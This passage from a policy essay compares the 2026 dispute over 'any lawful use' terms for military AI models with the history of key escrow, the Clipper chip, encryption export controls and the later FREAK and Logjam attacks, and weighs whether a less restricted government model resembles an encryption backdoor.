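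The wording leaves unclear whether approval can excuse only modifications or also a company's power to block or disable. The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), suggests the second reading, since it says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". OpenAI's filters prevent some uses, so the first reading would require OpenAI to remove them. Under the second, they could stay if the department approved them, though OpenAI might have to ask before each significant update.

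Anthropic's technical arrangement comes closer to what the memorandum calls for, because the company cannot control a model once it is deployed. Claude's trained refusals conflict with the new policy if they interfere with a mission, and the contract terms may too. A supplier could therefore meet the demand for reliability and still keep a short list of prohibited uses, if the government accepted the list when it signed the contract.

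NSPM-11 also gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close "the capability gap" between their staff and the public. It says that people in national security have worse models than ordinary customers because of bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers. Faster approvals and more suppliers would close that gap without removing any safeguards. The provision is therefore an argument for giving agencies the same models as the public at the same time, and it lends little support to giving them less restricted ones.

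The rest of the policy was to follow in stages. A revised directive on autonomous weapons, rules on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex were due by 3 September. Revised purchasing procedures and a joint strategy for managing AI risks were due by 3 October. Because the annex is classified, outsiders will be able to read only part of the policy that defines what the military is permitted to do.

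### Whose decision it is

The department starts from the widely accepted principle that in a democracy, officials who answer to voters should decide how to use military force, rather than company executives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot be sure a vital system will work when they need it if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

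That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell, and it doesn't settle which part of government should decide. Congress has passed no general law on when a model may choose a target, so "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the department. Voters have some control over that decision through the president, but much less than they would if Congress voted on it publicly.

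Anthropic's objection was also partly technical. A manufacturer can warn that its engine is unsafe above a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force that buys it. The air force may run its own tests and overrule the manufacturer, but it should want to hear the warning. Amodei made roughly this argument in an email of 15 January, saying that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

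The opposing claim, that a seller may decline to sell a particular use, has surprisingly wide support. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the appeals court upheld the department's decision to stop buying, which is a different matter from forcing a company to sell. Only the threat to use the Defense Production Act denied the claim altogether. (Apple had raised a related objection in 2016, when it refused to help the FBI unlock a phone.)

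The main disagreement is over what a company should lose by refusing. Normally it loses the contract. Losing work under other companies' defence contracts is a heavier penalty, and Hegseth's order against all dealings with Anthropic could have driven away customers who had no stake in the dispute. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Few companies could afford to refuse if it meant losing that much, so Lin's decision to strike down the wider ban did more to protect sellers than any general statement that they are free to refuse.

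The seller's claim has limits too. It is strongest when several companies sell comparable models, because one company's refusal is then only an inconvenience to the military. OpenAI's quick agreement showed that the military could look elsewhere. If one company were far ahead, or if all of them refused together, their terms would become national policy without anyone having voted for it. A supplier also has much more power if it announces a new restriction after the armed forces have built their systems around its model than if it states its terms at the start. Anthropic's two limits had been in its military terms throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On those facts, both sides were entitled to walk away from the deal.

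### What "lawful" rules out

Even if governments should set the limits, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law. For example, the Secretary of War issues the department's directive on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it. NSPM-11 required him to rewrite it within 90 days and to review it every year. If the directive is the only rule against a use, a Secretary who wants that use can make it lawful by changing the directive.

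Surveillance law is firmer, because it includes statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. But it has gaps. One of Anthropic's main examples was that agencies can buy data about citizens that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. NSPM-11 does little to fill these gaps, because the "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" it forbids was already forbidden. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little unfair, since the memorandum also bars the use of AI to censor free speech and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting civil liberties. But it doesn't specify what an agency may do with a lawfully bought database and a model that can read all of it.

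OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance with purchased data restricts the department even where the law may not, which the general term "any lawful use" cannot do. A legislature could write the same ban into a statute that covered every supplier. That would address the department's objection to companies making the rules, and would keep the limit in place even if the next company was willing to sign a contract without one.

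The term's weakness is more serious outside the United States. Where the law allows the state to censor newspapers or jail its critics, a contract for any lawful use would let the government use a model for both. A company could refuse to offer the term to such a government, but it would then be judging for itself what a government may do, which is what Hegseth objected to.

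## Key escrow: how it was meant to work and why it failed

A contract for "any lawful use" relies on the law alone to restrain a government. The US government proposed a stricter arrangement for wiretaps in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. To decrypt a phone call, police would need legal authority, normally a court order, and would also need two separate agencies to hand over parts of a key. The Clipper chip is the best-known example of key escrow, a scheme in which someone stores a copy of each encryption key so that the state can obtain it.

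The government developed the chip in a hurry after AT&T announced a device in 1992 that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls to anyone who had the same device. Blaze (2011), who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes what followed in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) drew up an alternative with government access built in. AT&T agreed to use it, and in return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices.

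### How the chip worked

At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key, a secret number used only for that call. The chip then scrambled the call with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for DES, the older US standard cipher, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to try.

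Each chip also had its own permanent key, the unit key, installed at the factory. The government kept a copy split into two parts, each held by a different federal agency. To rebuild the key, police would combine the parts with exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If one of the parts is random, neither part alone helps anyone guess the key.

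The session key reached the police through the Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit block that the chip sent with the encrypted call.

| Part of the field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the sending chip | 32 bits | Identifies which unit key the police need |
| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 bits | Unlocks the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

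The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen in, police would record the call and the field, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. They would send that number to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority, and combine the two parts of the unit key that the agencies returned. They would then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

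The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. Otherwise, anyone could have used the NSA's strong cipher while leaving out the field that gave police access.

### The government's case

Encryption posed a real problem for the government, because a court-ordered wiretap is useless if the police can't decrypt what they record. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use encryption to hide their communications, and listed the limits on the government's own access. The chip gave the police no new legal powers. They would have to show their authorisation to both key holders, and outside experts could examine the cipher and publish their findings. In February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno selected the two key holders and published the procedures for releasing keys, according to the Department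 of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994).

In theory, this was a serious safeguard, because an official who wanted to listen illegally would have had to deceive or corrupt people at two other agencies. Law-abiding users would also have gotten a stronger cipher than many of those on sale.

The scheme was voluntary, which made it easier to defend but less useful, because criminals could avoid phones that the government had announced it could tap. The best counterargument is that criminals mostly use whatever everyone else uses, just as they go on using ordinary phones despite wiretaps. But then the scheme could work only if nearly everyone bought the chip.

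### Blaze's forged field

The NSA let Blaze take home prototype cards for encrypting email and computer files, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. The cards contained Capstone, a sister chip to Clipper with the same escrow system. Blaze tested how well the chip forced users to send a working access field. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the chip enforced this requirement poorly.

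The receiving chip had the session key but not the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the encrypted 80 bits contained the session key or that the serial number was genuine. It could verify only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

A sender could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message as usual, even if the recipient didn't know about the forgery. A wiretapper who opened the forged field would find a meaningless serial number and session key.

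Each trial took about 38 milliseconds on the prototype, so a forgery took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for setting up a phone call but tolerable for email, fax or stored files, and Blaze built a file-storage program that used forgeries. Sixty cards working together would have needed less than 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had easier methods, such as having the receiver's device generate its own field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

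Blaze's attack broke only the state's guarantee of access. It did not let outsiders read anyone's messages, and it made users slightly safer because attackers could no longer target the access field.

NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic design objective and that use of the technology was voluntary. NIST had a point about phone calls, which Blaze agreed were perhaps the richest source of wiretap intelligence. Its point about voluntary use is weaker, because the government had wanted to offer a strong cipher without handing it to criminals, and a criminal with one of these cards could now use the cipher without giving the government access.

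The flaw was probably fixable. A checksum of 32 or 64 bits would have made guessing impractical, but the 128-bit field had no spare room, and lengthening it meant redesigning many parts of the system. Blaze suggested including only 64 bits of the session key and using the 16 bits this freed for a longer checksum. Police would then have to find the missing 16 bits by trial and error, which he thought would add a few seconds at most. The NSA planned to make later versions harder to fool. Other escrow designs were weak too. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung carried out attacks on some of them, including one that ran in software.

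### Why the scheme found no market

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip, and its device cost more than $1,000. The government tried to create demand by buying several thousand. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), the president ordered the Attorney General to pay for them with money from seized assets.

Private buyers had little reason to adopt Clipper. Software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper needed special hardware to protect its secret cipher. That hardware mostly benefited the police. Some businesses want spare keys for their own stored files, in case an employee leaves or forgets a password, but hardly anyone needs to recover a phone call after it has ended.

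Escrowed devices were even harder to sell abroad. US export law treated encryption as a weapon, and the government hoped to attract manufacturers to escrow by making escrowed devices easier to export. At first, though, it expected to license them mainly for American companies' own communications overseas. Two American agencies would have held the keys to an escrowed phone bought by a foreign bank, and a foreign manufacturer could offer the bank a phone without escrow.

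The political objections were about trust. A small panel of civilian experts reviewed Skipjack, but other cryptographers could not examine it, and the agency that had designed it also broke codes for a living. The government couldn't easily publish the cipher, because then anyone could have built a version without the access field. The scheme therefore depended on the secrecy that made people suspicious of it. (The NSA did publish Skipjack in 1998, when Clipper was already dead.)

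The White House had promised "two independent entities" to hold the keys, but both turned out to be parts of the federal government. That arrangement protects against one corrupt official but does much less for someone who fears the government as a whole.

Looking back in 2011, Blaze thought key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound checksum. The history supports him, since the government kept promoting escrow, under the name "key recovery", for years after his paper. It gave up around 2000, under pressure from the internet industry and some of its allies.

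### The case against escrow in general

By 1997 the argument had moved on from Clipper. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, argued that any escrow system that met the government's requirements would be expensive and dangerous, however well engineers designed it.

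Governments wanted access to all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and almost immediately. That requires secret keys that are extremely sensitive yet constantly available. A company can keep a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, but that is too slow for police who need it within minutes. So the keys must be on a network that links many police forces to many key holders, where an insider can leak them and an intruder can look for them. The scale of the system adds more mistakes and costs.

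Critics objected that companies were already selling key recovery products. In a second edition, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) replied that these products solved an easier problem, recovering keys on a small scale. It is harder to make sure that a very large system never releases keys to the wrong person.

The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits to law enforcement, so it shows that escrow has serious drawbacks but can't show on its own that they outweigh the benefits. It puts the burden of proving that the benefits are greater on escrow's supporters, which seems reasonable since they are asking everyone else to accept the risk.

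The demand returned in 2015, when FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages. Most of the group, with some new members, wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that the damage would now be greater than in the 1990s, for four main reasons.

One problem with key escrow was that good systems had begun to delete keys immediately after use, a practice called forward secrecy. This prevents a thief who steals a server's key today from reading last year's messages. If the police must be able to read old messages, someone has to keep the means of decrypting them, and that protection is lost.

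Complexity is another problem with key escrow. Any new feature can interact with existing ones and create a security hole, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the escrow feature. Police would also use it secretly, which would make thorough testing harder.

*Keys Under Doormats* also predicted that the stored keys would attract attackers, because whoever stole them could read everything the police could. Engineers normally protect such keys by storing them offline or splitting them between several holders, but police demands for fast access would make both impractical. Splitting the keys was the main safeguard the government had offered with Clipper.

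Finally, other countries would want the same access. A British company whose messaging app has users in China, for example, might have to give access to the Chinese police. The authors doubted that anyone could decide which states respected the law enough to take part.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. The point about deleted keys is almost a matter of logic for messages, but it matters less for backups, since the user has to keep a key to those anyway. The danger of concentrated targets depends on how good their security is, although outsiders had already taken over some wiretap systems built into phone networks. The point about other countries is a political prediction, so better engineering can't address it.

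### Replies and narrower proposals

Supporters of access can reply that the critics ignore crimes that go unsolved. The early evidence for this reply was poor. Abelson and colleagues recall that in 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Yet Blaze cites official wiretap figures for 2010 that show encryption in only six of 3,194 cases, and it didn't stop the police from getting the evidence in any of them. Investigators had found ways to read messages on the sender's or recipient's computer, where the messages are not encrypted.

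Those figures should not be too reassuring today. They cover only wiretaps that the police carried out, and a detective who expects to hear nothing useful may not ask for one. They also predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default. The FBI was wrong about the 1990s, but later warnings could still be right.

A stronger reply is that companies already hold large collections of keys. By default, Apple keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos in its own data centres, and can decrypt this data for the police. If every large store of keys were intolerable, this one would be too. But Apple runs a single system of its own design, and has offered most customers a setting that removes its access to these keys. The 1997 paper objected to a system that nobody could opt out of.

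Governments can also ask for less, since much of the danger in the 1997 argument comes from combining several demands. If access can take a week, whoever holds the keys can keep them offline. If access covers only one service, nobody has to coordinate thousands of developers. If it covers only stored data, it doesn't matter that message keys are deleted.

In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed a different kind of narrow access, in which a messaging company would silently add the police to a suspect's conversation. Nobody would have to store a master key, and earlier messages would stay protected. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, they also argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch services.

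This avoids the worst features of escrow. However, the app would have to hide a participant from its user, and everyone relies on that same app to show who is in a conversation. Other states could also demand the same method.

### The British order to Apple

Britain's dispute with Apple has tested some of these predictions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice". *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with later warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company must not reveal that it has received a notice.

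The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, the optional iCloud setting that keeps most keys on the user's own devices. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had ordered Apple to be able to provide access to data protected this way anywhere in the world. Apple did not announce any new means of access, and in February it stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK.

The order applied worldwide, which soon caused trouble with Washington. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. According to later press reports, Britain issued a new order in September, apparently covering only UK users. The US government, which had once promoted Clipper, was now objecting to another state's access, roughly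 the conflict that *Keys Under Doormats* had warned of in 2015.

Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers. The tribunal dismissed its first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. In their judgment of 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) cite a letter about the secrecy from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

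The British government had argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed and confirmed that Apple had received it. Keenan and Basri write that no court or tribunal had done this before against the government's wishes. In *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, Schneier (2026), a co-author of both escrow reports, remarked that people had more or less known about the notice already.

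The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new UK users still could not turn on the setting as of 21 November 2026. Existing users still had it but would eventually have to turn it off, and Apple had not set a deadline.

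The government says that elected governments and judges, not company boardrooms, should make such decisions, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. That description of the notice is fair for ordinary iCloud accounts, where Apple has always held the keys, but misleading for accounts with the stronger setting. Apple has no such ability for those accounts, so it would have to redesign or withdraw the setting.

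If the current notice covers only UK users, it is much narrower than Clipper's backers intended Clipper to be. It applies to one company and one country, and the police still need a warrant. If Apple can comply by withdrawing the setting, the notice also requires no new master key. Apple would then hold the keys for British customers who would have preferred to keep their own, and those customers would be at risk if someone broke into Apple.

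### Lessons from key escrow

- Let outsiders attack a control before anyone relies on it. The NSA's designers missed or accepted a checksum that one researcher could defeat with a borrowed card.
- A voluntary scheme has to offer its users something they want. Clipper's buyers would have paid over $1,000 for a feature that served the police, while criminals could buy something else.
- Secrecy costs trust even when there is a reason for it. Buyers couldn't examine Skipjack, and Britain spent almost two years refusing to confirm an order that newspapers had already described.
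- Divide control between institutions that are really independent of each other. Both of Clipper's key holders were federal agencies, which could not reassure people who distrusted the federal government.
- Ask for as little access as possible, and accept delay. The 1997 authors traced most of the danger to the demand for every key at any hour.
- Expect other states to want the same thing. Britain's first order to Apple reportedly reached users worldwide, and the United States objected.
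- Check predictions of lost capability against what happens. The FBI expected to lose most of its wiretaps by 1995, but encryption defeated none of those reported for 2010.

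## When the state had strong encryption and others had weak

Key escrow would have given everyone the same strong cipher, with a spare key for the state. The United States also had an older method, export rules that kept strong encryption from most foreigners. The strength of the encryption people could buy depended on who and where they were. These rules are the part of the crypto wars that most resembles tiered access to AI models.

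### Who could have what

According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), cryptography was largely the NSA's domain until the 1970s, and the government kept the most advanced techniques secret, mostly for military, diplomatic and intelligence use.

Everyone else in the United States could buy or sell encryption of any strength at home, but exporters normally needed the State Department's approval to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes a 1992 agreement with the software industry that allowed mass-market programs to be exported under much lighter rules if their encryption keys were only 40 bits long. Companies therefore made export-grade encryption, which they deliberately weakened so that they could sell it overseas.

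A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. The rules also limited public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts to break them instead of trying every value.

Some foreign customers could get more than this, so by 1996 there were several tiers.

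| User | Encryption available | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| US military, diplomats and intelligence agencies | Classified government ciphers | Not for sale |
| Customers in the United States | Any strength | None |
| Banks abroad | Any strength for moving money, and usually more than 40 bits for other messages | A licence for the other messages |
| US-controlled firms abroad | Usually more than 40 bits, often 56 | A licence, case by case |
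| Most other foreign customers | 40 bits | One review of each product |

Banks got special treatment because the national security agencies accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. In 1997 the U.S. Commerce Department let banks have the strongest available products without escrow, explaining that they had explicit legal duties and a record of providing information when the police lawfully asked for it. Banks could have strong encryption partly because the state had other ways to supervise them.

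The exceptions to the export rules left gaps. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files at one multinational company's customer support offices in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. By the time the council reported, outsiders were breaking such keys. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt a message protected by Netscape's export-grade encryption in eight days. In January 1996, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

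The weak version also spread inside the United States, where no law required it. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops, but the version on the internet had to be weak because foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weak version because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the council expected many not to bother. Writing two versions of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting both was not, so companies had a reason to sell everyone the weak one.

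### The Lotus Notes compromise

Lotus Notes, a program for office email and shared documents, was one of the products affected by these tiers. The news report *Crippled Notes export encryption* (1996) quotes the program's developer, Ray Ozzie, telling a conference in January 1996 that its foreign customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography". Lotus negotiated a compromise that let it export 64-bit keys if the US government could read part of each one.

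Charlie Kaufman, who worked on Notes, explained the scheme in a technical note he posted to a mailing list (Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*). The program chose a random 64-bit key to protect a piece of data. In the International Edition, it then encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the US government could read them and attached the result to the data.

An outsider who intercepted a message had to search 2^64 possible keys, or about 18 quintillion. The NSA could decrypt 24 bits of the key and search the other 40, which left 2^40 keys, or about 1.1 trillion, roughly 17 million times fewer. The student's graphics computer could test about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days, and trying every 64-bit key would take about 700,000 years.

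Lotus also had to stop users from deleting the 24 bits, and Notes had a better test for this than Clipper's short checksum. The recipient's copy of Notes had the full key, so it could encrypt the same 24 bits with the government's public key and refuse to open the message if the result differed from the one sent with it. Kaufman acknowledged that someone who modified the software at both ends could still bypass this test.

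The test created a new danger. To repeat the encryption, the recipient needed the random padding that the sender had mixed in, and the sender had to encrypt that padding too. An attacker who learned the padding could find the 24 bits separately in at most 2^24 guesses, then search for the remaining 40. That would take hardly any more work than the NSA faced, so the protection against outsiders would be almost gone.

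The scheme was clearly better for customers than ordinary export-grade products. It gave the NSA no more access than the agency already had, and it made the encryption 17 million times harder for everyone else to break. But the government's private key worked on every international copy, so anyone who stole it would have had the same advantage as the NSA. Unlike Clipper, the design required neither a warrant nor a second key holder.

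The scheme also applied to some Americans' messages. Two copies of the North American Edition could exchange messages without giving the government anything, but any message involving the International Edition carried the 24 bits.

Lotus announced all this publicly, and Ozzie called it a short-term solution while continuing to criticise the export rules. The arrangement still caused controversy in the Swedish press. Kaufman (1999), in *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, complained that people kept finding the old press release and presenting it as a secret. He was right that Lotus had hidden nothing, but foreign customers still had a reasonable objection, because the only outsider with a shortcut into their messages was another country's intelligence agency.

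### Why the tiers collapsed

The export rules had some success. The National Research Council concluded that they had slowed the spread of encryption, because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign ones offered encryption built into ordinary programs. Kaufman, who opposed the rules, conceded that most of the world's communications were still unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, so the rules can't explain all of the delay. The rules also didn't stop the major powers from getting encryption, since they made their own ciphers.

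Critics pointed to the growing supply of encryption from other countries. By March 1996, one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Many of the foreign products were poor. One British product accepted a one-character key, although its manual advised against short keys. The council added that American security products were not necessarily better. A foreign buyer who cared about security could still find a product, and could often get the American version too. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes how easily foreigners could get past the checks on where a download was going. Some American companies hired programmers abroad because they could import strong encryption more easily than they could export it.

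Source code, the text of a program as its author writes it, was even harder to contain. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. American rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program and, at first, even his academic paper about it.

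He sued, and in May 1999 he won in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government argued that it was regulating what code does, not what it says. Two of the three judges replied that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the First Amendment protects it even though a computer can also run it. They objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not appeal to a court. The rules were also odd in practice. Anyone could export a printed book of encryption code, but needed a licence to send the same code on a disk. "Export" even included showing the code to a foreigner inside the United States. (The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also applied to foreign nationals.)

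In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government added a large exception to its rules before that hearing could take place, and a lower court eventually dismissed the case. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a similar challenge in Ohio, wrote in a statement on LinuxSecurity that his case, in the Sixth Circuit, became the leading ruling that the First Amendment protects programs.

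The lawsuits probably did more for published code than for commercial products. The Ninth Circuit had expressly left open whether its reasoning covered compiled programs. Industry had pushed for years for looser export limits on those programs, since about half of American technology companies' sales were abroad. The government began loosening the limits well before Bernstein won on appeal. O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography* notes that in 1997 it raised the limit to 56 bits for some firms and let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit encryption to banks.

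The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) describes the new rules, which came in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Exporters of free public source code needed no review and only had to submit a copy or its web address. Foreign governments could buy ordinary retail products but might still need a licence for anything else, so they faced tighter restrictions on those other products than private customers did.

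### How the weak settings came back

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. In the 1990s, American websites had to support both strong encryption and the weaker export-grade kind so that foreign browsers could connect securely. Browsers later stopped requesting the weak settings, but many websites still accepted them after 2000. Leaving the settings on broke nothing, so few people had a reason to check them.

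In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used these settings against modern browsers. An attacker who could intercept the connection changed the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit public key and its genuine signature. Browsers should have rejected a weak key they had not asked for, but a bug made several accept it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key and read or alter everything that followed.

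Breaking one of these keys took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing, which would have been too slow to attack a single visit to a website. But common server software created one export-grade key when it started and reused it until someone restarted the machine, so an attacker could break the key once and use it against every vulnerable visitor whose connection they could intercept.

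On the day of the announcement, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys, as did 9.6% of the million most popular domains. A week later the share of servers had dropped to 6.5%, but the share of popular domains only to 8.5%. Most of the affected servers had belonged to a few large web hosting companies, which could fix thousands of machines at once. Smaller operators were probably slower to act.

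The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's page for public tips. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site. An outside company hosted that site, so none of the agency's secrets were at risk, but visitors could have seen a forged page. A week later, the US Senate's website was still listed as vulnerable.

A second attack, Logjam, followed two months later. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method two computers can use to agree on a secret key, which relies on a very large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. This time the fault was in the protocol, not just in particular browsers. The website signed the weak prime it sent, but the signature did not cover whether the connection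 was normal or export-grade. An attacker could therefore request an export-grade connection from the website and pass off its answer to the browser as a normal one.

Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of the same two primes. After spending a week on each prime, researchers could break each connection in about 70 seconds. By 2015 a university team could do what only a well-equipped agency could have done in the 1990s.

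These percentages count vulnerable websites, not people who lost anything. Export-grade encryption was only part of the cause, since FREAK also relied on a browser bug and Logjam on a protocol flaw. But without the old export-grade settings, neither attack would have had a weak key to break. Browser makers soon released fixes, but David Adrian, one of the researchers, later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

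### Reserved strength and deliberate weakness

The government's classified ciphers caused no comparable problems, because they ran on government equipment and public websites never had to support them. Secrecy may have held back civilian cryptography, which is a real harm but hard to measure. But there is no evident case in which the public became less safe because soldiers and diplomats had better ciphers.

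The harm came from making other people's encryption worse. The weak encryption was meant for foreigners, but it reached American customers almost immediately because they used the same software, and it later exposed the government's own websites. This history gives little reason to object to the government having a special version of a technology, but strong reason to object if the state keeps its advantage by weakening the protection everyone else relies on.

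It also shows that such a weakness is hard to remove. The government changed its rules in January 2000, but nobody had the job of finding the old settings and turning them off.

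## How far the comparison with encryption holds

Export-grade encryption made the public less safe, while the government's classified ciphers did the public no obvious harm. A less restricted AI model for government could resemble either, but several writers in 2026 compared it to a backdoor.

During the week of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Galligan, in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, argued that removing a model's guardrails for the Pentagon is like building a backdoor into a cipher. In this comparison "all lawful purposes" is the new form of "lawful access", a common official phrase for reading encrypted data with legal authority. A few days later Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, traced the same pattern from Clipper to Anthropic. Put together, their argument has five premises:

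1. To serve the state, a company has to create something new, such as a retrained model or a setting that turns off refusals.
2. The new thing works for whoever controls it, whatever the company intended.
3. Nobody can keep it to one customer, because others will steal it, copy it or demand their own.
4. Loosening a safeguard for one user makes all the other users less safe.
5. A promise of lawful use prevents none of this.

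If all five are true, a less restricted model is as bad an idea as Clipper, however worthy the agency that wants it.

### Testing the premises

Changing a contract term creates nothing new by itself, since the same model stays on the same machines. Galligan answers that the product changes later, the first time someone uses the new terms to object to a refusal. This prediction is reasonable, since the General Services Administration went on to propose a ban on refusals, though it later dropped the idea. But changing the model is a separate decision that a company can contest separately.

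A company that supplies a less restricted model may not have to build much, because refusal training usually comes late in development and the company will often have an earlier version that refuses far less. An encryption backdoor can't be stolen until someone builds it, but a less restricted model often exists already, so the risk depends more on how many people can reach it and who holds copies.

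A permissive model works for whoever controls it, since it can't reliably tell a soldier from a thief. But while a thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to any Clipper phone they could tap, stealing a permissive model would give them a capable assistant for attacks and no special way into other people's conversations or computers. Each target would still have its own defences. The theft could do great damage to badly defended systems, but the thief's advantage would shrink over time if, as Leicht expects in *Locked Down*, models that anyone can download eventually pose the same dangers as today's frontier models.

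The history of encryption makes it plausible that a special version of a model made for governments would spread to other users, through theft or political pressure. Whether this happens with AI depends mostly on where the model runs and who else can demand that version.

The comparison's weakest premise is that an exception for one user harms all the others. Lee and colleagues write that changing a safety design for one powerful user "creates vulnerabilities that affect all users". That was true of Clipper, because every buyer's phone would have contained the government's means of access, but it isn't true of a separate government model. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when working with classified material without having to change the public versions of Claude. The cryptographers' main objection to escrow therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary purchase of a government variant.

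The last premise, about promises, is correct, and the promise for AI is weaker than the one cryptographers rejected. Under Clipper, police at least had to show their legal authority to two other agencies, while "any lawful use" adds no such step. The law may still require a warrant for a particular search, but nobody outside the agency has to see it before the agency uses the model. As Galligan points out, governments also act on legal theories that courts later reject.

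### Whom the safeguard protects

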